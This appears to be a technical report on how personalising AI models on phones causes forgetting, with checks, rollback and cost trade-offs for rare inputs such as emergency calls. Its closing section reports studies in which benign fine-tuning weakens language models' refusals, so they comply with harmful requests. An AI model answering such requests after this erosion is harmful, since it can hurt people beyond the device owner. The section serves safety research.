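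The results for the voice-assistant adapter are less even. The repair brought the model's mathematics score back from zero to 35.8%, close to the original 39.3%. But on questions about social situations, the score stayed at 38.0% after the repair, compared with 54.7% originally.

The average also includes some new learning, because the side networks and hypernetwork were trained on labelled examples for the same 15 general tests, though not on the test questions themselves. On one set of science questions, a repaired model scored 65.4%, compared with 51.4% for the original model. Because the training examples and the tests covered the same kinds of request, the experiment doesn't show whether the gate would open, or the correction would help, for other kinds. The models were also fine-tuned for tasks, not for individual people.

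If a phone keeps its adapter separate, the same kind of gate could switch the adapter off and restore the original model's answer exactly, without having to learn a correction. HyperRepair seems more useful when the developer has merged the adapter into the weights and cannot easily separate them.

### Personal facts outside the weights

Some personalisation needs no training on the phone. To recognise the names in someone's contacts, for example, the phone can give the speech recogniser a list of them. *Fast Contextual Adaptation with Neural Associative Memory for On-Device Personalized Speech Recognition* describes a recogniser with an external memory for this purpose. The memory splits each stored phrase into pieces and links each piece to the next. As the recogniser processes speech, it uses the sounds to look up likely next pieces and adds what it finds to its features. An empty entry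 covers speech that matches none of the phrases.

The test recordings were sentences with difficult names, read aloud by 100 people. For each recording, the memory held five phrases, one of which was spoken in the recording. The table compares the memory with weight training and with an older method. The older method uses a separate component to re-score possible transcripts in favour of the listed phrases. All figures are percentages.

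| Method | Word error rate | Spoken names it recognised | Names in its transcripts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 36.0 | 12.3 | 98.1 |
| External memory | 28.8 | 61.9 | 90.4 |
| Re-scoring, with the listed phrases favoured too strongly | 46.8 | 77.2 | 4.7 |
| Five rounds of weight training | 29.2 | 57.1 | 95.2 |
| External memory and weight training | 26.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |

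The memory alone did slightly better than five rounds of weight training. With the memory empty, the error rate was 35.9%, almost the same as with no memory at all, so deleting the stored phrases undoes the personalisation. Weight training lowered the error rate further, but brought back the risk of forgetting.

A memory can still cause errors while it is in use. The share of names in the transcripts that were wrong rose from about 2% to 10%. Strong re-scoring recognised the most names before any training, but nearly all the names it wrote were wrong. A stored contact whose name sounds like "poison" could lead to the same mistake as retrained weights. But the owner can delete the contact, whereas nobody can find and remove one name from a set of weights.

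Jiang and Lin tested a memory-based method, kNN-Per, that protected other inputs no better than fine-tuning did. It leaves the global model unchanged and stores examples from the client. For each new image, it finds the ten most similar stored examples and combines their labels with the global model's answer. Jiang and Lin chose the memory's weight by testing on the client's own data, then applied that weight to every image. In the very uneven setting, the method scored 89.2% on the client's images and 32.5% on other clients' images. Although the method kept the original model, the fixed weight let the stored labels outweigh that model's answers.

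Giving a language model personal facts through the prompt also avoids forgetting, but it only works for information that someone can write down or look up. A list of phrases won't help a speech recogniser with the unusual vowels of someone who has a speech impairment, and these users often gain the most from training the model's weights.

### The cost of choosing the original

The phone needs a rule for choosing between the original and personalised models, and tuning this rule on the user's data can defeat its purpose. Suppose the personalised model is right on 87.8% of usual photographs and 32.6% of a rare kind that makes up 1 in 1,000, while the original is right on 64.3% of both. A fairly good rule sends 90% of the rare photographs to the original, along with 5% of the usual ones, picked more or less at random:

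| | Personalised model only | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Usual photographs | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| Rare photographs | 32.6% | 61.1% |
| All photographs | 87.7% | 86.6% |

The rule nearly doubles accuracy on the rare photographs, but overall accuracy falls by more than a point. The improvement on rare photographs adds only 0.03 points to overall accuracy. A phone that tuned the rule for the highest overall score would stop using the original network. To avoid this, the developer has to give rare inputs extra weight or accept a small loss on common ones.

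Keeping the original network means that once somebody notices the damage, the phone can remove the exits, adapter or stored phrases and return to the shipped behaviour without downloading anything. The phone could also offer a button to try again without personalisation. The button would help a speaker who sees the wrong transcript of "call poison control" before the phone acts on it, but not one whose phone has already started calling a relative.

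## What can a device check before it accepts a personalised model?

A phone can test a personalised model on examples supplied by the developer, or compare the model's outputs with those of the original. Both checks can run before the user sends a rare input. But a small general test set mostly measures average forgetting, so to protect a particular rare ability, the developer needs to include test examples of it.

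Sim and colleagues called for acceptance criteria after their simulated speech recognisers drifted over many rounds of training. In *Training End-to-End Speech-to-Text Models on Mobile Phones* (2021), Zitha, Suresh and colleagues write that their criteria use the loss and the word error rate on validation data, which is kept out of training. *On-Device Personalization of Automatic Speech Recognition Models for Disordered Speech* (2021) adds that the decision is automatic and comes at the end of each round.

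A gate should also test the whole system the user will run. In *Fast Contextual Adaptation with Neural Associative Memory for On-Device Personalized Speech Recognition*, the re-scoring version's word error rate rose from 29.4% to 30.0% over five rounds, even with Sim and colleagues' safeguard. The rate rose because training had changed the network without taking the re-scoring into account.

### A small test set from the developer

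The most direct check for forgetting is to test the new model on source data and reject it if the error rate has risen too far. The obstacle is size. The validation set in *ValSub*, the Samsung study by Mehmood and colleagues, has 5,000 recordings and lasts six hours, which would take up about 690 megabytes as uncompressed audio. They looked for 100 recordings, about seven minutes of speech, that would give nearly the same result:

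1. They sorted 5,000 other recordings into 12 groups of similar voices and drew six sets of 24 recordings from each group, to stand in for 72 users.
2. They fine-tuned the recogniser on each set with four combinations of learning rate and training length. After each of the 288 runs, they measured forgetting on the full validation set.
3. They drew 20 random subsets of 100 validation recordings and scored each by how closely its forgetting figures matched those of the full set.
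4. They kept the ten best subsets, combined halves of them into ten new ones, and replaced a tenth of the recordings in each new subset at random. They repeated this for 650 generations.

This is a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by selection, recombination and random changes. It runs entirely on a server and needs no data from real users.

The phone then uses the subset to decide when to stop training. After each pass over the user's data, it measures the word error rate on the 100 recordings. If the rate exceeds the original model's by more than a set limit, the phone stops training and restores the last weights that were within the limit.

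Mehmood and colleagues tried this on seven people, each with 100 commands for opening apps or contacting someone. (One chart gives the number of users as 42, which may count several samples per person.) The table shows how far, on average, the number of training passes differed from the number selected using the full validation set. The maximum was 15 passes.

| Test set | 1% limit | 1.5% limit | 2% limit | Average |
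|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the search | 2.86 | 3.83 | 3.48 | 3.39 |
| Random subset 1 | 2.71 | 4.07 | 4.57 | 3.78 |
| Random subset 2 | 8.17 | 6.79 | 5.86 | 6.94 |
| Random subset 3 | 10.36 | 8.88 | 6.71 | 8.65 |
| Recordings the original model got fully right | 5.86 | 5.29 | 5.02 | 5.39 |

The chosen subset did best on average, but the first random subset nearly matched it and did slightly better at the strictest limit. With that random subset, training usually stopped immediately, which happened to be close to the stopping point indicated by the full set at that limit. With the other two random subsets, training usually ran to the end or nearly so.

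The error also varies irregularly with subset size. At the 1.5% limit, a chosen subset was off by 2.21 passes with 50 recordings, 3.83 with 100, 7.88 with 500 and 3.76 with 1,000. Mehmood and colleagues suspect that larger subsets need a longer search. With seven users and differences this uneven, luck could account for much of the ranking.

Small subsets are so erratic because the original model makes few errors on them. If a subset has 100 recordings of about ten words each, and the error rate is 9.4%, as on the validation set, the model makes about 94 errors. A 1.5% relative rise is 1.4 errors, so two extra wrong words are enough to end the training.

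The check in the last row of the table, which follows an idea from Sim and colleagues, may detect forgetting better than its score suggests. On recordings that the original model transcribed perfectly, a new model cannot do better, so gains cannot hide losses. Results on the full validation set, the standard used here, combine gains and losses.

### What an average leaves out

The search selects recordings that reproduce average forgetting, so it does not specifically look for rare kinds of input. A random draw of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of missing a kind that makes up 1% of the source data, and a 90% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%.

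Even the full validation set would often fail to reveal losses on the rarer kind of recording, because it would have only about five of them. If the model got all fifty of their words wrong after training, the overall error rate would rise by about 1.1% relative to its starting value, which is still within the 1.5% limit.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *CFA* that, in larger models, a stable average can hide a large drop in one skill. They took models that process images and text and trained them on a single subject using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and is rewarded for good ones. Average scores on ten other tests stayed roughly flat, while the score for counting objects in pictures fell by as much as 67%.

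The worst-k curve is an alternative to averaging over all the tests. For k = 1, it gives the relative change on the test where performance fell most. For k = 2, it gives the average change over the two worst tests, and when k includes every test, it equals the ordinary average. A phone could compare results across kinds of input in the same way and reject a model if its worst results are too poor, but it would still need examples of each kind.

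### Choosing examples by importance

A developer could instead ship a probe set, a fixed collection of labelled examples chosen because an error on them would matter. The set would include "Call poison control" even though people rarely say it, and the device could test the model on that phrase even if the owner had never said it.

The developer can choose test recordings that the global model transcribes correctly, so that any error the personalised model makes on them is new. If training has made the model fail on 14% of inputs of one kind, a test with 20 varied recordings of that kind has a 95% chance of detecting at least one error, but it may miss smaller losses.

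The recordings take up little storage. With 20 three-second recordings for each of 100 kinds of input, the total is 100 minutes of speech, or about 18 megabytes when compressed at 24 kilobits per second. A recogniser that works ten times faster than real time would transcribe them in ten minutes, whereas one training pass over 60 recordings took about 20 minutes on the faster phones that Zitha and colleagues tested.

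Language models take longer to check because they generate their answers token by token. At 20 tokens per second, two thousand answers of 100 tokens each would take nearly three hours. The phone could save time by computing only the probability the model assigns to a stored answer, but this check might not reveal that the model no longer follows instructions properly.

The acceptance rule needs to tolerate some harmless changes in output. If each of 2,000 probes had a 0.1% chance of such a change, such as "OK" becoming "okay", a rule that allowed no changes would reject 86% of undamaged models. The developer could allow one or two changes for most kinds of input and none for emergency calls. The test should also exclude probes used for replay, since a model can learn those exact recordings without recovering on other inputs of the same kind.

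Voices are harder to check because the probes would normally come from other speakers, while training changes how the model handles its owner's voice in particular. A developer could ask the owner to read out twenty important phrases during setup. Synthetic speech in the owner's voice would save the owner that effort, but errors in the synthesis could be mistaken for errors in the recogniser.

In practice the developer has to choose what goes into the set before knowing what training will damage. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they used curated examples from five areas of ability to limit forgetting during training. On six further tests, the model kept its ability to read text in images, which the examples covered, but got worse at understanding diagrams, which they did not. Its largest loss was 29.9%. Owners could add phrases that matter to them, such as the name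 of a medicine, but few would think to add requests they have never made.

### Comparing outputs without labels

If a phone still has the original model, it can run the original and personalised models on the same inputs and count how often their answers differ. When each input has only one right answer, this count is an upper limit on forgetting, because any answer that was right before training and wrong after it must have changed. If 3% of answers differ, the personalised model has forgotten the right answer for at most 3% of those inputs.

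This limit isn't much use on the user's inputs, because personalisation is meant to change answers there. The early-exit system described above compares answers in the background on such inputs, so it also can't catch a loss on a rare input until one arrives. Most answers should stay the same on stored or generated inputs from outside the user's distribution, so a high rate of disagreement there is a warning. The phone can run this check without labels or a request from the user, but the stored or generated inputs must include the rare kind.

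The device might not even need meaningful inputs for its check. In one version of their training method, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues penalised changes to the model's outputs on sequences of random tokens. With 640 or more sequences, this limited forgetting about as well as curated examples did, or better. A phone could also compare two finished models on random tokens, though the study tested only the training penalty. Their theory implies that random tokens do not protect abilities close to the new task, and recognising "Call poison control" is very close to recognising the everyday calls on which the model trains.

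A device can also estimate a model's errors from its confidence scores. In the simplest version, a transcript of ten words with an average confidence of 90% counts as one expected error. Paulik and colleagues, who used word confidences on Apple's phones, also suggest using a slower, more accurate model for reference answers. If the personalised recogniser turns "poison control" into a relative's name and gives each word 95% confidence, the estimate is a tenth of an error when the true number is two. The original model or a separate one should therefore do the scoring. On live requests, this check also can't detect a loss on a rare input until that input occurs.

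A phone can also monitor a model after installing it, using a sequential test that updates its result with every input. Suppose requests normally fail 5% of the time and the developer wants to detect a rise to 20%. The phone starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 4 after each failure and by 0.84 after each success, and raises an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the failure rate stays at 5%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Without labels, the phone would have to count a sign such as an immediate repeat of the request as a failure.

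At a true failure rate of 20%, the alarm takes at least 21 inputs on average to go off. If a device handles 50 requests a day and only 1 in 1,000 is of a particular kind, it takes more than a year to receive that many inputs of that kind. Running the test on all requests together doesn't help, because failures this rare barely change the overall failure rate.

### Can the user's own inputs predict forgetting?

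*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that forgetting depends on how far the model's outputs have moved on the new task, measured by the same KL divergence that distillation uses. If this held on phones, a phone could estimate the loss on old abilities from the owner's everyday inputs, with no labels, source data or rare inputs.

In their clearest experiment, they trained a small network on images of clothing and handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it to label each even digit with any even digit and each odd digit with any odd digit. Many sets of answers satisfy this task, so equally accurate networks could differ greatly in how far their outputs had moved. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the clothing images, while curves based on how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%.

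Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which correct answers would change the outputs least. Training on those answers caused less forgetting than any other method they tried, so KL was more than a by-product of forgetting in this network. In language models with three billion weights, trained on mathematics, science or tool use, the curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. They attribute the weaker fit to noisy measurements, and don't yet know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

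Later evidence that KL predicts forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and losses on other tasks, or about 27% of the variation. It estimated KL from only 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the difference from earlier results, but in some comparisons a larger KL did not come with more forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) assumes the relationship, so it is not a replication.

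*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that KL on the new task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the old and new inputs are sufficiently alike. Luo, Wang and colleagues trained models on five visual reasoning tasks in sequence and compared one method with and without a penalty on this KL. The penalty raised final average accuracy from 48.5% to 52.2% for a model with four billion weights, but brought no consistent gain across three model sizes. This is evidence about whether penalising KL reduces forgetting, which is a slightly different question from whether KL predicts forgetting.

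They also prove a limit on forgetting, but it uses KL on the old inputs. For scores between 0 and 1, it is:

change in average score ≤ √(H × KL / 2)

H is the number of tokens in an answer, and KL is the average KL divergence per token. For a classifier, H is 1, so a KL of 0.02 limits the loss to at most 10 percentage points. For answers of 100 tokens, the same KL allows a loss of up to 100 points, the largest possible.

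A device can't tell from the user's inputs alone whether a personalised model still handles rare inputs correctly. In the two-weight model from earlier, (2, 2) and (1, 3) change the output on the common input equally, but only (2, 2) spoils the answer on the rare input. A large change in output could be a good reason to reject a model or test it more thoroughly, but a small change doesn't show that rare abilities have survived. Before using KL, a developer would also have to work out what level is acceptable, probably by personalising models for volunteers on a server and testing them on source data.

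### Rollback and reset

Every check will let some damaged models through, so the phone needs a way to restore an earlier version (rollback). It saves a copy of the trained weights before each change and reloads that copy if the new version fails. Zitha and colleagues built this into their phone software, which saves the weights during training and can reload them later. If the loss and error rate rise after a training pass, the phone tries one more pass and stops if they rise again.

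A device that keeps several versions of its model can find out when an ability disappeared. If a phrase stopped working and stayed broken, a phone with twelve monthly versions could find the training round that caused it in about four tests, by repeatedly halving the range. Twelve adapters of 35 megabytes each would take up 420 megabytes. Restoring the version from before the damage also discards everything the model has learned since, including the names of new contacts.

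Storing weights at lower precision saves space, but Sim and colleagues found that converting them to low precision and back between training rounds could stop a recogniser from learning effectively. Adding noise to the stored weights at the start of each round solved the problem.

A periodic reset can limit forgetting even if nobody notices a fault. Every few rounds, the phone discards the personalised weights and trains again from the global model. In the earlier example, the model lost three points on rare inputs and gained half a point on usual ones each round. A reset every three rounds would limit the loss to 9 points, instead of 30 after ten rounds. It would also limit the gain to 1.5 points, unless the phone still had enough old examples to relearn from.

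Resetting before every round prevents any build-up, but the model is then personalised using only the data currently in the store. Phones will need some reset procedure in any case, because an adapter trained for one global model may not work with the next one the developer ships.

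## When does forgetting rare inputs do harm?

Forgetting a rare input does harm when someone later sends that input and the resulting errors outweigh the benefits of personalisation on other inputs. If nobody sends it again, forgetting it does no harm. A developer has to judge which is more likely, and there are good arguments for both.

### The case for specialisation

A global model has to handle accents the device's owner doesn't have and objects they never photograph. Leontiadis and colleagues argue that a much smaller model, fitted to one person's situation, can be both faster and more accurate. Their system could match the original classifier's accuracy on a user's images with as little as a twenty-fifth of the weights, and its later exits did even better. On this view, a classifier can forget hundreds of objects without harm if its user never photographs them.

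The argument is strongest for people whom the global model serves badly. Huber and colleagues achieved most of their speaker's improvement with 1.4 hours of recordings, which brought the word error rate down to 15.8%. A LoRA adapter, which often causes less forgetting, made 15% to 39% more errors than full fine-tuning on the same data. Limiting the change to the weights would therefore have reduced the benefit to this speaker, who now talks more often and uses the app as a fallback.

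*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* describes an app that repeats its developer's words in a clear synthetic voice. He uses it for everything from ordering coffee to explaining research ideas. He hears the output too, so he can repeat himself when it is wrong, and most errors delay him by only a few seconds. He has little reason to accept worse recognition of his own speech to keep the recogniser accurate on strangers' voices.

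### The case against forgetting

How often someone sends an input is a poor measure of how much it matters. People rarely call poison control, report a gas leak or photograph a mushroom they are about to eat, but a wrong answer on those occasions could do great harm.

A user's past is also an incomplete guide to their future. People move, fall ill and have children, and a phone has no training examples from an emergency that hasn't happened yet. Someone who buys a specialised tool can see what it is for and keep another for other jobs, but the owner of a personalised model doesn't know which abilities it has lost.

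### Weighing frequency and cost

Both arguments fit into one comparison. Personalisation pays if:

share of usual inputs × gain in accuracy × cost of a usual error > share of rare inputs × loss in accuracy × cost of a rare error

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a speaker's requests is "call poison control". Personalisation raises accuracy on all other requests from 90% to 95%, but lowers it on this one from 90% to 40%. Over 10,000 requests, the phone makes about 500 fewer ordinary errors and, on average, 0.5 more errors on the emergency call. Personalisation therefore does net harm if a failed emergency call is more than about 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary error.

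If an ordinary error wastes five seconds, the break-even cost is about 83 minutes:

| Cost of a failed emergency call | Saved on usual requests | Added cost of failed emergency calls | Does personalisation pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute, to dial by hand | 42 minutes | 30 seconds | Yes |
| 83 minutes | 42 minutes | 42 minutes | Break-even |
| 1 day in hospital | 42 minutes | 12 hours | No |

The break-even point depends heavily on the other numbers. If personalisation improved the usual requests by only one point, it would break even when a failed emergency call did as much harm as just 200 ordinary errors, or 17 minutes. If instead training did the same damage to 100 kinds of request, each as rare as this one, they would make up 1% of the total, and the break-even harm per failure would be about ten ordinary errors, or 50 seconds.

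This comparison treats a thousand small annoyances as equal to one serious harm, and many people would reject that. It also has to include harm to people other than the device's owner. Even when personalisation does more good than harm, a developer who could get the same benefit with less forgetting should do so.

The hardest numbers to obtain are the shares, because they refer to what people will send in future.

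### When someone else uses the phone

A phone that has adapted to its owner's voice may also have to understand a partner, a child or a neighbour. TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*, which summarises figures from the mobile industry's trade association, says that most people who use mobile internet have their own device, but that shared access remains common among women in India, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Business Recorder reports that 28% of women who use mobile internet in Pakistan rely entirely on someone else's phone, compared with 4% of men. A borrower's requests may be rare in the phone's data, but forgetting how to handle them could affect every request that person makes.

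*Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (Raja, Ganesan and colleagues, 2025) reports how well one person's speech recognition model works for another. The researchers fine-tuned a small version of Whisper for each of eight speakers with dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by damage to the nervous system, and then tested every model on every speaker. The word error rate averaged 36.9% with the speaker's own model and 54.2% with someone else's.

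The original model's average error rate was 70.9%, so someone with a similar impairment would on average do better with another person's model than with the original. A bad match could do the most harm to the speaker with the clearest speech, whose error rate was 8.0% with their own model and 16.5% with the most severely affected speaker's model. These tests were small, with about two hours of recordings in all.

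A borrower with ordinary speech is probably at greater risk. In the audiobook experiments by Diwan and colleagues, personalisation could double the number of errors on other people's speech. Separate profiles would avoid the conflict if the phone could tell who was speaking and had enough recordings of each person. Researchers have measured phone sharing and recognition errors, but the harm to people who borrow a personalised phone is an inference from those measurements.

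### After a move or a change of habits

People's writing changes, usually slowly. In *WASP*, Xie, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared texts by the same person on a similarity scale where identical texts score 1. Amazon reviews written less than a week apart averaged 0.488, and those more than two years apart averaged 0.438. For scientific abstracts, the average fell from 0.423 within the same year to 0.357 after more than ten years.

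They also gave a language model some of a person's earlier texts in the prompt and measured how well it predicted later ones. The most recent texts helped most. The oldest reviews gave about a third as much benefit, and the oldest abstracts made predictions slightly worse than no history. This experiment shows that old data becomes less useful, but it didn't train the model on the texts, so it didn't test forgetting.

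The evidence on sudden changes of opinion comes from simulations. Xie and colleagues created artificial users who reversed their opinion of a film genre. An adapter trained on all their ratings, old and new, predicted the new opinion 51% of the time, which is about chance. Their system, a hypernetwork that updates the user's adapter as new ratings arrive, predicted every reversal correctly. It also kept 99.7% of the opinions that the new ratings didn't cover.

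In *COPE* (2026), personalisation and task-completion scores fell when simulated users switched to new subjects, then recovered with further training. *SPRInG* (2026) argues that an adapter trained once on a fixed history will miss later changes in preference.

For common inputs, the harm from a change in someone's circumstances may be temporary. Someone who changes jobs will use the new vocabulary every day, so the phone can learn it at the next round of training. An emergency call may happen only once, so learning from the failure comes too late.

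### Inputs that return with the seasons

Wildlife cameras provide the best data on seasonal change. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) assembled at least six months of records from each of 546 fixed cameras. They divided the records into periods of about 30 days or longer, fine-tuned a classifier on all the images so far, and tested it on the next period. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than the original model at each of 20 representative cameras, averaging 53.2% accuracy compared with 75.8%.

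Changes over time were only part of the cause. When Jeon and colleagues trained on images from every period, including the test periods, ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras. The two most common species account for about 71% of a typical camera's images, leaving few examples of the others. Training a LoRA adapter with a loss that corrects for this imbalance raised average accuracy on the next period to 82.2% at the 20 cameras.

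These scores give every species equal weight, so if one species appears a hundred times less often than another, an error on the rarer one counts a hundred times as much. This suits ecologists, who are often most interested in the rare species. Fine-tuning would probably score better if every photograph counted equally.

Eight cameras had records longer than a year. With the improved method, a model that stopped adapting after the first quarter of the periods averaged 73.1% on the remaining ones, below the original model's 76.2%. One that stopped after three quarters averaged 82.7%, though over a different, shorter span of later periods. Jeon and colleagues also tried to predict whether an update would help in the next period, using the model's confidence or the features of the new images, but both methods did about as well as random guessing.

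It is still unsettled whether seasonal forgetting happens on phones. A recogniser might lose the names of ski resorts over the summer, but nobody seems to have followed phone users through a year to check.

### When an error is dangerous

For the camera traps that Tu and colleagues studied, the gains and losses from personalisation were nearly equal if every error is equally serious, so treating a missed new species as even slightly worse than other errors would count against personalisation. In their toxic-fungi experiment, training on harmless species made a classifier miss poisonous ones more often. This was a deliberately extreme case, so it can't show how often the same thing would happen to someone who photographs mushrooms.

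No published experiment seems to have measured whether personalisation damages recognition of emergency phrases, and the 50-point loss in the worked example is invented. The harm from an error depends on whether the phone waits for confirmation before it calls. A wrong transcript might delay the user by ten seconds if it does, and do much more harm if it doesn't.

### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for advice on robbing a bank. Most people never make such requests, so their data contains few or no refusals, and further training on it can weaken the model's ability to refuse. A harmful answer could then hurt someone other than the device's owner.

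In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken refusals even when the training data was harmless. Later work shows that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the model, the training data and the test.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on several harmless datasets, with four LoRA settings for each. They then sent the models 1,840 unsafe requests and used an automatic judge to count harmful responses. The table gives some of their results, in percent, for the settings with the highest task accuracy.

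| Model and training task | Task accuracy: before | Task accuracy: after | Harmful responses: before | Harmful responses: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights: maths problems | 45.9 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| Qwen, 4 billion: maths problems | 57.7 | 72.8 | 27.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama, 1 billion: yes-or-no questions | 42.1 | 87.3 | 9.4 | 17.1 |
| Qwen, 8 billion: multiple-choice science | 86.4 | 91.0 | 6.8 | 35.8 |

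The jump in the last row is hard to trust because models trained to answer with a single letter sometimes answered unsafe requests that way too, and the judge often marked these meaningless answers as harmful. Measured safety also depends on the choice of requests. After training on maths problems, the larger Llama model seemed safer than the original on one collection of unsafe requests and less safe on another.

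Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore want researchers to measure safety and capability together. Developers usually choose the settings that work best on their task, so the resulting model is the one whose safety matters in practice. Checking whether the answers make sense would also help distinguish a model that has become dangerous from one that has stopped answering properly.

Measuring both safety and accuracy also shows how much accuracy is lost to a safety fix. SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a trained adapter to preserve safe behaviour, reduced the larger Llama model's harmful responses from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered its maths accuracy by less than a point. The safest version reduced harmful responses to 2.5% but lowered accuracy by almost 19 points.

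In a larger study from November, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Among LoRA versions of the seven main models, this happened in 54 of the 63 trained on general instructions or code, but in only 3 of the 42 trained on maths problems or medical exam questions.

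Even this pattern has exceptions. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on the same maths problems, including in a Llama model that still refused almost every harmful request in Cao and colleagues' experiments. Changing only the random seed could also change the compliance rate by up to 26 points.

The ability seems to be masked rather than erased. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal numbers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The same classifier, applied unchanged to the fine-tuned models, still separated the requests almost perfectly at the end of the request. Just before the answer began, the separation was much weaker in models that refused less. The information was still there, although this doesn't prove that the models used it.

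None of these experiments trained a model on one person's data, but refusals began to weaken early enough in training to matter for personalisation on a phone. In the runs that ended with weaker refusals, compliance typically rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first 25 training steps. Those steps used only 200 examples, and some of the personal histories that Geyko and colleagues trained on contained more.
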